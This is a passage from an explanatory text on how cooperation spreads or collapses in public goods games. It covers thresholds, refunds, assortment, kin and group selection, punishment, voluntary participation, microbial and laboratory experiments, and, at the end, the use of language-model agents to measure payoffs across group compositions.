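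Chance can also carry a population back to free-riding. Pacheco and his co-authors cite an earlier finding in economics that, with very rare mutation, populations playing the two-player stag hunt spend nearly all their time without cooperation. The rule that only the return in a full group counts explains the difference. With rare mutation, contributors to a threshold good have the larger long-run share if b/c exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n), whatever the threshold. Contributors therefore have the advantage in Santos and Pacheco's population at 100% risk, where b/c is 10 and the bound is 6.7. Free-riders have it in the piano example, where b/c is 4 and the bound is above 5.

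If a population is small enough for chance to matter, it may also be so small that there is no share at which contributors earn more than free-riders. Pacheco and colleagues give an example with groups of ten, a threshold of five and a return factor of 12. In a population of 20, contributors earn more only when they make up about half of it, while in a population of 40 they earn more at every share above a tipping point.

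Committed contributors, who contribute regardless of what they earn, can move a population past the tipping point deliberately. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) gives an example with ten agents. An agent earns 4 by keeping to the status quo; if it switches, it earns 1 for each other agent that has switched. If five commit to switching, the remaining five can each earn 5 by following them. Fewer are enough if agents differ in how many others must switch before switching is worthwhile for them. In another example, one agent's switch makes switching worthwhile for a second, whose switch makes it worthwhile for a third, and so on through all ten. In the piano town, by contrast, everyone has the same payoffs, so committed contributors would have to make up more than 28.6% of the population.

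In Heal and Kunreuther's example of unleaded petrol, early adoption by the United States and Germany made adoption easier for Italy. They also cite a finding that each country's ratification of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, made others more likely to ratify. These cases fit the theory, but they aren't controlled tests, and early adopters of unleaded petrol also lowered the cost for everyone else.

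Early contributors don't always lead others to contribute. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira describe a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes where saving the local school requires $100,000 in legal fees. A developer who owns 50 of the homes would lose $1 million if the school closed, and so would gain by paying the whole bill. The other owners would then have no reason to pay. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which communication helped prosocial players keep contributing when their group fell behind, but had no effect on genuine free-riders. Committed contributors may therefore be better at keeping a group going than at persuading free-riders to contribute.

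Refunds remove the risk of contributing to a project that fails. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) describes a threshold game in which contributors get their money back if the group falls short. An agent then pays c only if at least m − 1 others contribute, so

G(x) = b · P(exactly m − 1 others contribute) − c · P(at least m − 1 others contribute).

With refunds, contributing in the piano example pays more than free-riding at every share of contributors between zero and 73%. The tipping point disappears, and any population with some contributors moves towards a stable mix of 73% contributors. If the benefit falls from 4 to 2, contribution would die out without refunds, but with them there is still a stable mix of 54%.

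The theoretical case for refunds is strong, but refunds have limits. They don't reduce the temptation to let others do the work, which is why the stable share of contributors rises only from 71% to 73%. They also give contributors almost no advantage when contributors are rare, because few groups reach the threshold. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with 1% contributors takes about 300 units of time to reach 50%. Organisers also can't refund time that people have already spent. A contract that takes effect only when enough people sign avoids that problem, and Oliver and her co-authors consider contracts most suitable for goods with increasing returns. The theory does not establish how people respond to refunds in practice.

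Smaller groups may help too. Santos and Pacheco argue that many local climate agreements are more likely to succeed than one global agreement. In their model, however, the effect on the tipping point depends on whether the threshold shrinks with the group. For a large population in which the cost is a tenth of the risk (c/p = 0.1), the crossings are:

| Group size (n) | Contributors needed (m) | Tipping point | Stable mix |
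|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 12 | 2 | 1% | 29% |
| 12 | 6 | 27% | 65% |

Reducing the group from 12 to 4 members lowers the tipping point from 27% to 4% if half the members must contribute. If two contributors are enough at either size, it raises the tipping point from 1% to 4%, although more agents contribute in the end.

Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), argue that larger groups can be more likely to produce a shared good, unless its cost rises with the number who share it. Defending a school costs about the same whether 100 or 1,000 homes depend on it, and a larger neighbourhood has more money and is more likely to include a large potential contributor, such as a developer. Splitting a group also works only if each part can produce the good for itself. A region can clean up its own rivers, but it can't stabilise the global climate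 by meeting a regional target.

Károlyi and Scheuring show how contribution can collapse when groups shrink but the threshold stays fixed. They leave some places in each group empty, as in a sparse population of bacteria. An empty place has the same effect as a free-rider, since it contributes nothing. At the stable mix in the piano example, contributors fill 71% of all places. If agents occupy only 80% of the places, 89% of the agents contribute, and if they occupy 60%, all of them do. But if they occupy fewer than 29%, contribution collapses, because even a population of only contributors is below the tipping point. A rising share of contributors could therefore be an early warning of collapse, and Károlyi and Scheuring suggest testing this in laboratory cultures of microbes.

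## How sorting into groups changes who earns more

In most of the models so far, groups form at random, so contributors meet other contributors no more often than free-riders do. Many real groups form in other ways. Bacteria divide and stay next to their descendants, and people choose whom to live with. If contributors end up mostly with each other, they can become more common even though free-riders do better in every mixed group.

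Suppose there are two groups of ten agents. Group A has eight contributors and group B has two. A free-rider leaves 1 + 5p offspring, where p is the share of contributors in its group, and a contributor leaves 0.8 fewer. The parents then die.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring per contributor | 4.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
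| Offspring per free-rider | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Contributors' offspring in total | 33.6 | 2.4 | 36 |
| Free-riders' offspring in total | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Share of contributors afterwards | 77% | 13% | 58% |

The share of contributors falls from 80% to 77% in group A and from 20% to 13% in group B, but rises from 50% to 58% overall. Group A leaves 43.6 offspring and group B leaves 18.4, so group A's high share of contributors counts for more in the total. This is Simpson's paradox, which also explained how contributors could do better than free-riders in random pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* entry gives a medical example in which treated patients recover more often than untreated ones overall, but less often among men and among women separately.

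The two groups play a linear game. A contribution adds 0.5 to each of ten members and costs the contributor 0.8, so r is 6.25. Since r is less than n, any contributor would leave 0.3 more offspring by free-riding.

### Why groups have to re-form

If the two groups stay separate, contributors' share of the whole population rises for two more generations, to 67%, because group A makes up more and more of it. But free-riders are also spreading inside group A, so contributors are below half by the seventh generation and eventually disappear.

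The share of contributors can keep growing if the offspring mix and form new groups that again differ enough in composition. If every new group had 58% contributors, their share would fall to 52% a generation later. The more productive groups must also supply more of the next generation's members. If groups A and B supplied equal numbers, contributors would make up 45% of the new population instead of 58%.

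### Assortment

Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, measure how far the two types differ in the company they keep. Their measure of assortment is

ρ = P(C|C) − P(C|D).

P(C|C) is the probability that a randomly chosen companion of a contributor also contributes, and P(C|D) is the same probability for a companion of a free-rider. In groups A and B together, P(C|C) is 0.64 and P(C|D) is 0.36, so ρ is 0.29. This ρ is unrelated to the fixation probabilities ρ_C and ρ_F.

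In the linear game, each contribution gives every member rc/n. A contributor has (n − 1)P(C|C) other contributors in its group on average, while a free-rider has (n − 1)P(C|D). A contributor also receives rc/n from its own contribution and pays c. Its average payoff minus a free-rider's is therefore

rc/n − c + (n − 1)ρ · rc/n.

This is positive if

ρ > (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

For the kitchen with n = 5 and r = 3, the threshold is 2/12, or 0.17.

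Assortment works because it lets contributors live with more contributors, on average, than free-riders do. Suppose each of an agent's housemates is of its own type with probability ρ and is otherwise drawn at random from the population. If x is the share of contributors in the population, a contributor's housemate contributes with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)x, and a free-rider's housemate with probability (1 − ρ)x. If half the town cleans and ρ is one sixth, a cleaner lives with 2.33 other cleaners on average and a free-rider with 1.67. That difference is worth 0.4, which exactly offsets what a cleaner loses on its own contribution.

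The condition doesn't contain x, so if assortment stays constant and above the threshold, the share of contributors grows from any starting level, even when they are rare. But in the kitchen example, more than one in six of rare contributors' housemates would have to be contributors too, which is unlikely without some cause such as common descent. Cooney and colleagues describe a population of nests in which a proportion ρ of a young animal's interactions are with its nestmates.

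The assortment threshold rises with group size. With r fixed at 3, it is 0.17 for groups of five, 0.26 for groups of ten and 0.33 for groups of 100. It approaches 1/r as groups grow, because the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor falls toward zero.

Assortment can also be negative. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) gives the example of a population in which every group contains exactly one contributor. Each contributor then has only free-riders as companions, while each free-rider has one contributor among its companions, so free-riders earn more however large r is. Free-riders also earn more at any r when the whole population is one group.

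### Chance differences between groups

Groups formed at random also differ in their share of contributors, and small groups differ more because chance variation averages out less. If half the population contributes, the standard deviation of a group's share of contributors is 35 percentage points for pairs, 22 for groups of five and 5 for groups of 100.

This variation alone doesn't make contributors earn more than free-riders in the linear game when r is below n. In a large population with random groups, both types have the same number of contributors among their other group members on average, so ρ is zero and free-riders still earn more at every share of contributors.

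The same condition can be written in terms of the variance between groups. If offspring numbers rise linearly with payoffs, the overall share of contributors grows only if the variance of the groups' shares is above x(1 − x)/r. Random groups have a variance of x(1 − x)/n, so contributors need a variance more than n/r times as large, or 1.67 times in the kitchen example. The variance is 0.09 in groups A and B, above the 0.04 needed there, whereas random groups of ten would have a variance of 0.025.

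### Bacteria in wells

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the paradox with two engineered strains of *E. coli*, producers and non-producers. Producers released a molecule that switched on a gene for antibiotic resistance in both strains. They also carried a fluorescent marker, which let the researchers count them and may have accounted for part of their slower growth.

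Mixtures with different starting shares of producers grew in an antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within each mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. The correlation between a mixture's starting share of producers and its final size was 0.988. Across 19 trials, producers' share of ten pooled mixtures rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

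The researchers chose the mixtures in that experiment, but in the next one they left composition to chance by diluting a 50:50 mixture so heavily that only a few cells landed in each of 288 wells. These founders multiplied without the antibiotic, and their descendants then grew with it for 12 hours. Producers' overall share rose if the average number of founders per well was small enough. The team then repeated the process starting from a population with 10% producers, pooling all the wells after each round and founding new cultures with two to three cells on average. After five rounds, more than 95% of the cells were producers.

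This result may seem to conflict with the finding that random variation isn't enough. But the founders came together at random, whereas the cells that shared the molecule were their descendants. If k founders multiply equally, two cells from the same well have the same founder with probability 1/k, so ρ among the descendants is 1/k. In a large group playing the linear game, contributors need ρ above 1/r, which means that k must be below r. Random founding can therefore favour producers if there are few founders and each contribution yields enough. (The calculation is only a guide, because the benefit to the bacteria may not have been linear.)

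The producers' overall advantage also depended on how long the groups grew. Chuang and colleagues note that if cultures grow until growth stops, one with 20% producers reaches about the same size as one with 80%. Groups with more producers then contribute no more to the next generation than other groups do, so producers lose their overall advantage.

### A fungus with and without fusion

The bacterial experiment began with both types present, but in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) waited for free-riders to arise by mutation. They worked with *Neurospora crassa*, a fungus whose colonies can fuse and share their nuclei. Much of a colony's growth supports the production of spores, so a nucleus can free-ride by investing less in growth and more in getting into the spores.

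Eight lines came from a strain that fuses freely, so all the spores in a tube grew into one shared colony. Another eight came from a mutant that can't fuse, so each spore formed its own colony of nearly identical nuclei. The researchers moved 1% of the spores to a fresh tube twice a week for 31 transfers, or about 205 generations. Spore production fell in all eight lines with fusion, to about a third of the original level on average, but didn't change significantly in the lines without fusion.

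Every line with fusion contained at least one type that produced fewer spores than the ancestor when grown alone. Most of these types still increased relative to the ancestor when they started as 10% of a mixture. Two of them had no significant advantage over a strain they couldn't fuse with, which is good evidence that their advantage over the ancestor depended on access to a shared colony. This test matters because the two treatments used different strains, which could have differed in more than their ability to fuse.

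Separation didn't keep out free-riders completely. Three of the lines without fusion also contained types with low spore production, although the drop was significant only by a lenient statistical test. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that such types might exploit enzymes or cell contents that leak from neighbouring colonies. Free-riders usually didn't take over when fusion was possible, either. After ten more transfers, seven of the eight lines still contained both types, and in one line the researchers tested, free-riders had an advantage only when they were rare.

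West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, describe a similar pattern in bacterial experiments, in which producers outcompete non-producers only if most of their companions are close relatives. Genetic data from natural populations of two bacterial species suggest an average relatedness of about 0.8. If that number equals ρ, a contribution to a linear good in a large group needs to yield only 1.25 times its cost. This threshold assumes that offspring compete across the whole population. If relatives compete mainly with each other, much of the advantage disappears, as it does when groups A and B supply equal numbers to the next generation.

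### Group selection and kin selection

Biologists have two ways to describe how contributors spread in populations sorted into groups. Group selection, or multilevel selection in its modern form, separates competition within groups from differences in growth between groups. Kin selection compares what a helper loses by helping with what others gain, weighted by how closely related they are to the helper.

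The first description commonly uses an equation by George Price, which Chuang and colleagues apply to their bacteria. For groups that start at equal size,

average growth × change in x = covariance of growth and p + average of (growth × change in p).

Here p is a group's share of contributors, and growth is its number of offspring per member. For groups A and B, the covariance is positive (0.378) because the group with more contributors grows more. The last term is negative (−0.128) because the share of contributors falls within both groups. Dividing their sum, 0.25, by the average growth of 3.1 gives the rise of 8 percentage points.

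The second description uses Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. A costly behaviour spreads if the benefit to others, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the net cost to the actor. In groups A and B, a contributor gives its nine companions 4.5 offspring in total and loses 0.3 itself. Using ρ = 0.289 as relatedness, contributors leave 0.289 × 4.5 − 0.3 = 1.0 more offspring on average than free-riders. Multiplying this difference by x(1 − x) gives 0.25 again.

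Van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, proved that Hamilton's rule always gives the direction of selection in linear public goods games if relatedness is defined as P(C|C) − P(C|D). Group selection and kin selection descriptions of these games therefore give the same prediction.

They can come apart if the benefit is nonlinear. Suppose a good worth 2 to each member requires all three people in a house to contribute, at a cost of 1 each. A contributor then earns 1 in a house of contributors and −1 in any other house, while free-riders always earn nothing. Here are two towns with the same share of contributors and the same assortment:

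| Contributors in the house | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses in town A | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Houses in town B | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

In both towns, x is one half and ρ is one third. But only 40% of contributors in town A live in a house where everyone contributes, compared with 60% in town B. Contributors therefore average −0.2 in town A and 0.2 in town B, so selection favours free-riders in A and contributors in B. No rule based only on x, ρ and a fixed cost and benefit can predict both outcomes. Price's equation gives the right answer in each town, but only because it uses the growth of every kind of group.

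Supporters of Hamilton's rule can make it hold by redefining cost and benefit. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen objects that this amounts to working backwards from the answer. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), Allen presents van Veelen's more recent general version of the rule as part of an emerging theory of nonlinear cooperation.

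The dispute is also about causes. West and Griffin regard group selection as a different way of doing the same mathematics, and "assortment" as another name for kin selection. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) similarly treats the two views as perspectives on one process. According to van Veelen, defenders of group selection often accept the equivalence but deny that it makes group selection any less real.

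Fletcher and Doebeli argue that assortment is the basic requirement for contributors to spread, and that kinship is only one way to produce it. They imagine two different genes that each make a cell contribute. An experimenter always pairs a carrier of one gene with a carrier of the other, and free-riders with free-riders. Both genes spread, although no carrier helps another carrier of the same gene. Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the example is very artificial, but it shows that contributors can spread without helping genetic relatives.

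A positive covariance between groups in Price's equation doesn't show that any agent's success depends on its group. Suppose a gene gives its carrier one extra offspring and affects nobody else. Groups with more carriers still grow faster, so the covariance is positive. Martins and Nomura (2026) make the general point in *Beyond formal equivalence* that a difference between groups may partly reflect selection on individuals. Of the 94 studies they reviewed, 68 discussed whether the two descriptions are equivalent. Only 12 of those affirmed it without qualification, and three rejected it outright. Most of the others said that it depended on the case, or that the descriptions were mathematically equivalent but explained different things. Only one author classified the studies, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

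Relatedness can still help predict cooperation when benefits aren't linear. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, compared bacteria from the human gut and found that relatedness helped predict how many genes for cooperation a species has. Group size also had a significant effect, as expected if some of these goods need enough contributors before they provide a benefit.

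## Conditional contribution, punishment and leaving

In the linear game with random groups, the gain from contributing is the same whatever the share of contributors (−0.4 in the kitchen example with r = 3). But agents that can see what others have done may react, and their reactions change that gain. A housemate may stop cleaning because others have stopped, fine those who don't clean, or move out.

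### Personal thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled people who join an activity only once enough others have. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person. This is different from the threshold m, which is the number of contributors a good requires. Granovetter's main example was a riot, in which each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He also applied the idea to strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

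A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. In a crowd of 100 with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

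If a share x of the crowd has joined, the share in the next round is F(x), the proportion of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The crowd stops growing where F(x) = x. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25%. About 4% of the crowd joins if the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13.

A group in which everyone contributes can unravel in the same way. Suppose five housemates have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each cleans if at least that many others cleaned the week before. If all five are cleaning, they all continue. Then the housemate with threshold 0 moves out and a free-rider moves in. Each remaining cleaner now sees only three others cleaning, so the one with threshold 4 stops. The one with threshold 3 then sees only two others cleaning and stops too, and one more stops each week until nobody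 cleans. If the free-rider had replaced the housemate with threshold 4, the other four would have kept cleaning.

In a single round of the linear game, money gives nobody a reason to have such a threshold. It can do so if the same people meet repeatedly. Suppose houses form at random and stay together for ten weeks. Some people always free-ride, while conditional contributors clean in the first week and afterwards only if all four others cleaned the week before. In a house with a free-rider, each conditional contributor loses 0.4 by cleaning in the first week and then stops. In a house of five conditional contributors, everyone earns 20 over the ten weeks, whereas any one of them would have earned only 2.4 by free-riding. If x is the share of conditional contributors, their average gain over free-riders is

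G(x) = −0.4 + 18x⁴,

which gives a tipping point at 39%.

If conditional contributors tolerate one free-rider, the tipping point falls to 22%, but free-riders can persist. A free-rider in a house with four conditional contributors earns 24 over the ten weeks, 4 more than by joining them. Above the tipping point, the population settles at a stable 92% conditional contributors. Conditional contribution can therefore give a linear good the same pair of crossings as a good that needs a minimum number of contributors.

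### Conditional contributors in the laboratory

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, measured how people respond to others' contributions. They put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Each student chose a single contribution and filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three contributed the single amounts they had chosen. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

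| Type of response | Students |
|---|---|
| Gave more when others gave more | 22 |
| Gave nothing whatever others gave | 13 |
| Gave more up to a point, then less | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

Only four students matched the others' average exactly. Most conditional contributors gave somewhat less than the others did, and 11.9% of the entries in their tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues note that Axel Ockenfels got similar results in an earlier experiment with a comparable design.

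These responses could explain why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. For example, a group might have one free-rider and three people who each give 90% of what the other members gave on average in the last round. If those three start by giving 10 tokens each, the others' average is only 6.7 for each of them, because it includes the free-rider's zero. They each give 6 tokens in the second round, 3.6 in the third and 1.3 in the fifth. In a group of four such people, each would still give 6.6 tokens in the fifth round. If free-riders are as common as in the Zurich sample, about three quarters of random groups of four contain at least one.

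Fischbacher and colleagues call their explanation tentative, and it assumes that people's responses don't change with experience. The students gave almost identical answers when they filled in a second, hypothetical table, but they had played only one round in between. This is weak evidence about how they would respond after ten disappointing rounds. The decline in contributions is well established. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) cite a survey of 12 experiments in which people gave 40 to 60% of their money on average in the first rounds. By the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

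A conditional contributor can respond to a free-rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other contributors. A fine hurts only the free-rider.

### Fining free-riders

Let a punisher be a contributor who fines every free-rider in its group. Each fine costs the free-rider β and the punisher γ. (In this section, β is the fine and not the strength of selection.) If k of an agent's companions are punishers, that agent avoids k fines by contributing, so its gain from contributing is

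c(r/n − 1) + βk.

In the kitchen with r = 3 and β = 0.5, this is −0.4 + 0.5k. A single punisher in the house is therefore enough to make cleaning worthwhile. In random groups, if a share z of the others are punishers, an agent has (n − 1)z punishers among its companions on average. Contributing then pays if

z > c(1 − r/n)/(β(n − 1)),

which is 0.4/2, or 20%. More punishers are necessary if people compare themselves only with their own housemates. An ordinary contributor then starts 1 behind a free-rider, so it takes three punishers in the house to put contributors ahead.

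The punishers themselves need a larger share, because they also pay for the fines. A punisher has (n − 1)(1 − z) free-riders among its companions on average, in a population with no other contributors. With γ = 0.2, a punisher's average payoff minus a free-rider's is

−0.4 + 2z − 0.8(1 − z) = −1.2 + 2.8z.

The tipping point is therefore at 43% punishers. Punishment is hard to establish when free-riding is common, because it lowers each punisher's payoff by 0.72 per round when 90% of the population free-rides. It is easier to maintain once free-riding is rare. When only 5% free-ride, the loss falls to 0.04 because there are few free-riders to fine.

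Unlike punishment, which costs more when free-riders are common, rewards cost more when contributors are common. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, modelled both costs in a two-player game where contributors pay either to fine free-riders or to reward other contributors. Peer punishment raised contribution most in their model, but peer reward was better for the population's total payoff. A fine lowers the payoffs of both people involved, whereas a reward raises the total if it is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver.

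### Free-riding on punishment

Contributors who never fine anybody are second-order free-riders, because they benefit from enforcement but leave it to others. When 5% of the population are free-riders, these second-order free-riders earn 0.04 more per round than punishers. When there are no free-riders, the two types earn the same, so selection doesn't maintain the share of punishers. That share can drift below 20% of the population. Free-riders then earn more than ordinary contributors and spread, and the cost of punishing rises while there are few punishers.

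The problem is less severe if punishers also produce more together. Wang and colleagues extended their result about returns in full groups to a game with punishers. Under weak selection and rare mutation, the only returns that matter are those in groups made up entirely of ordinary contributors or entirely of punishers. A higher return in all-punisher groups makes punishers more common in the long run.

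Another remedy is to have an institution impose the fines. In the model by Nguyen and colleagues, the institution doesn't compete with the agents, so selection can't remove it however much it spends. Fining free-riders directly was the only form of institutional punishment that worked consistently. Subsidising contributors who fined or rewarded others raised both contribution and total payoffs, while subsidising contributors who did neither had little effect. But somebody has to fund an institution, and the model assumes that it already exists.

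### What people do when they can punish

Fehr and Gächter tested punishment with 112 students in Zurich, using groups of four and the same payoffs as in the experiment with contribution tables. They played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it. After seeing what each member had contributed, a student could assign punishment points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points for the same target cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group every round.

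| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

A student who cared only about money would never have punished anyone, especially in a group about to break up. The experimenters shuffled the order of contributions on the screen, so members of a lasting group couldn't track one another from round to round. Students punished anyway, and more heavily the further a person's contribution fell below the group's average. In lasting groups, students who gave less than everything and were fined gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

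Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible and fell as soon as it ended, which suggests that much of the effect came from the threat of punishment. Earnings followed the pattern that the formula for punishers predicts. Punishment lowered average earnings at first, when there were many low contributors to fine. In groups that stayed together, it raised average earnings from the fourth round onwards, and by the last round people earned about 20% more than without it. When groups changed every round, it raised average earnings only in the last two rounds.

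Second-order free-riding didn't undermine punishment in these groups, but the experiment hardly tested selection against punishers. Each student arrived with an existing willingness to punish, and ten rounds gave punishers little opportunity to copy people who didn't punish.

Punishment doesn't work equally well everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping the groups fixed. One token spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by three. Without punishment, contributions declined almost everywhere. With it, they held steady or rose, but at very different levels. These four cities illustrate the range:

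| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

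Students in all the cities punished people who gave less than they did, with only modest differences in severity between cities. The cities differed more in how much students punished people who gave as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Average contributions were lower in cities where students did this more (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge was probably one motive, since people who had been fined tended to punish high contributors more in the next round.

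Antisocial punishment makes contributing less profitable. Suppose a share w of the others fine contributors by the same β. In the kitchen example, the gain from contributing becomes −0.4 + 2(z − w), so contributing is profitable only if the share who fine free-riders (z) exceeds the share who fine contributors (w) by more than 20 percentage points. If 40% fine free-riders and 25% fine contributors, contributing still loses money.

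Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where surveys found greater tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The correlations don't establish that these conditions cause antisocial punishment, which also varied with many other national characteristics. Antisocial punishment can't explain all the differences in contribution, because participants in cities that later had more of it already contributed less in the first round, before anyone in the experiment had experienced punishment. The expectations people brought with them may also have mattered.

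### Leaving the group

Punishment requires people to know who free-rode. Leaving doesn't. In the model by Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, some agents stay out of the public goods game and receive a small fixed payoff instead. The game gives n random agents the chance to take part, and only S of them accept. The group's output is still r times its contributions, but now only S members share it. Each participant's gain from contributing is therefore

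c(r/S − 1),

which is positive if S is below r. With r = 3, contributing loses 0.4 in a group of five, breaks even in a group of three and gains 0.5 in a pair. An agent left without any companions receives the fixed payoff.

The average gain therefore depends on the share of agents who stay out. For groups of up to five with r = 3 and c = 1, it is:

| Share who stay out | Average number of participants, counting the agent | Gain from contributing |
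|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −0.40 |
| 25% | 4 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.20 |

Contributing pays on average if more than about 46% stay out, although free-riders are still ahead within each group (Simpson's paradox again).

The result is a cycle. When most agents contribute, free-riders earn more and spread. Once free-riders are common, the game yields so little that agents earn more by staying out. As more agents leave, groups shrink until contributing is worthwhile again, and contributors' success draws agents back in. Hauert and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, because each type gives way to the next.

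Suppose staying out gives a payoff of 1. Under the replicator equation, the population circles around a mix in which 46% stay out and the rest divide equally between contributors and free-riders, without settling at this mix or moving steadily away from it. If agents instead learn by occasionally switching to whichever option is currently best, the swings die down and the population approaches the mix. If r is 2 or less, contributing brings no gain even in a pair, and the population in the model mostly stays out, with only brief bursts of contribution.

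The option to leave prevents universal free-riding without making anyone much better off. Over a full cycle, each type averages exactly what agents earn by staying out. In the example, that is 1, compared with 2 if everyone took part and contributed. Contributors can do better if agents interact only with neighbours on a grid. In groups of up to nine on the grid, contributors survive in the compulsory game only if r is above about 3.9, but with the option to leave they survive whenever r is above 2. But at low values of r, the average payoff on the grid can fall below 1, which is less than agents would earn if everyone stayed out.

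*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested the cycle with students by manipulating the decisions that players saw, so that one option appeared to be the most common. When free-riding seemed most common, staying out soon became the most frequent choice. When staying out seemed most common, players shifted to contributing, and when contributing seemed most common, they shifted to free-riding. This is stronger evidence than fluctuating contributions alone would be, because the researchers set the apparent shares themselves and could test each part of the cycle separately. Average contributions also stayed substantial, whereas they usually dwindle in compulsory games.

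### A resource that runs down and recovers

In the game with an exit, the share of agents who leave immediately changes the gain from contributing. A shared resource can have a similar effect after a delay. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) describes a model, published by Joshua Weitz and four co-authors in 2016, in which free-riders degrade the environment and contributors restore it. The state of the environment affects which type earns more. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) summarises the assumption behind such models as a loop in which a rich environment favours free-riders, who deplete it, and a depleted one favours contributors.

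A simple version needs only one more equation. Let s be the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). Suppose groups have five members, c = 1, and the return factor falls from 7 when the resource is exhausted to 3 when it is full, since restoring a ruined fishery is worth more than improving a healthy one. The game is linear at any given moment, with a gain from contributing of 0.4 − 0.8s. If the resource grows when more than half the population contributes and shrinks otherwise, the two equations are

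dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.4 − 0.8s)

ds/dt = κs(1 − s)(2x − 1),

where κ is how quickly the resource responds. Suppose the resource is nearly full and most agents contribute. Contributing loses money, so the share of contributors falls, but the resource keeps growing until that share drops below one half. It then shrinks, and contributing starts to pay once it is less than half full. By then contributors are scarce, so the resource goes on shrinking for a while before enough of them return to restore it.

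Small swings around x = 0.5 and s = 0.5 take about 20 units of time if κ = 1 and about 63 if κ = 0.1. If the resource changes slowly, anyone who observes only part of a cycle can therefore mistake a temporary rise in contribution for a permanent one. With these equations, a population keeps repeating the loop it started on. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles* found that if imitation responds non-linearly to payoff differences, populations can instead approach a limit cycle, a single loop that attracts them from different starting points.

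The cycle requires contributing to be profitable when the resource is low. If the return factor rises only to 4 as the resource runs out, contributing always loses at least 0.2. Contributors then disappear, and the resource never recovers. Many resources also change on their own. A fish stock can regrow if left alone, and a building decays without maintenance. According to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), Tilman and co-authors extended the model to resources that renew themselves, decay or have their own tipping points.

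## What AI agents earn in groups of different composition

To predict whether contributors will spread, we need to know what contributors and free-riders each earn at every share of contributors. Field biologists rarely have all of this information. It is easier to collect for AI agents because an experimenter can run the same game many times with any mix of the two types. Most recent experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each agent receives the rules and the history of the game as text and replies with a move.

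Researchers pick two types of agent and run groups with every possible mix of the two. A group of six has seven possible compositions, from six agents of one type to six of the other. Plotting each type's average payoff against the composition gives a version of Schelling's diagram based on measured rather than assumed payoffs.

Groups of only contributors or only free-riders matter as much as mixed ones. A mixed group is enough to measure the difference in earnings between its contributors and free-riders, but not how much an agent gains by contributing. Determining whether universal contribution is stable requires data from a group of only contributors, to tell whether its members would gain by switching to free-riding.

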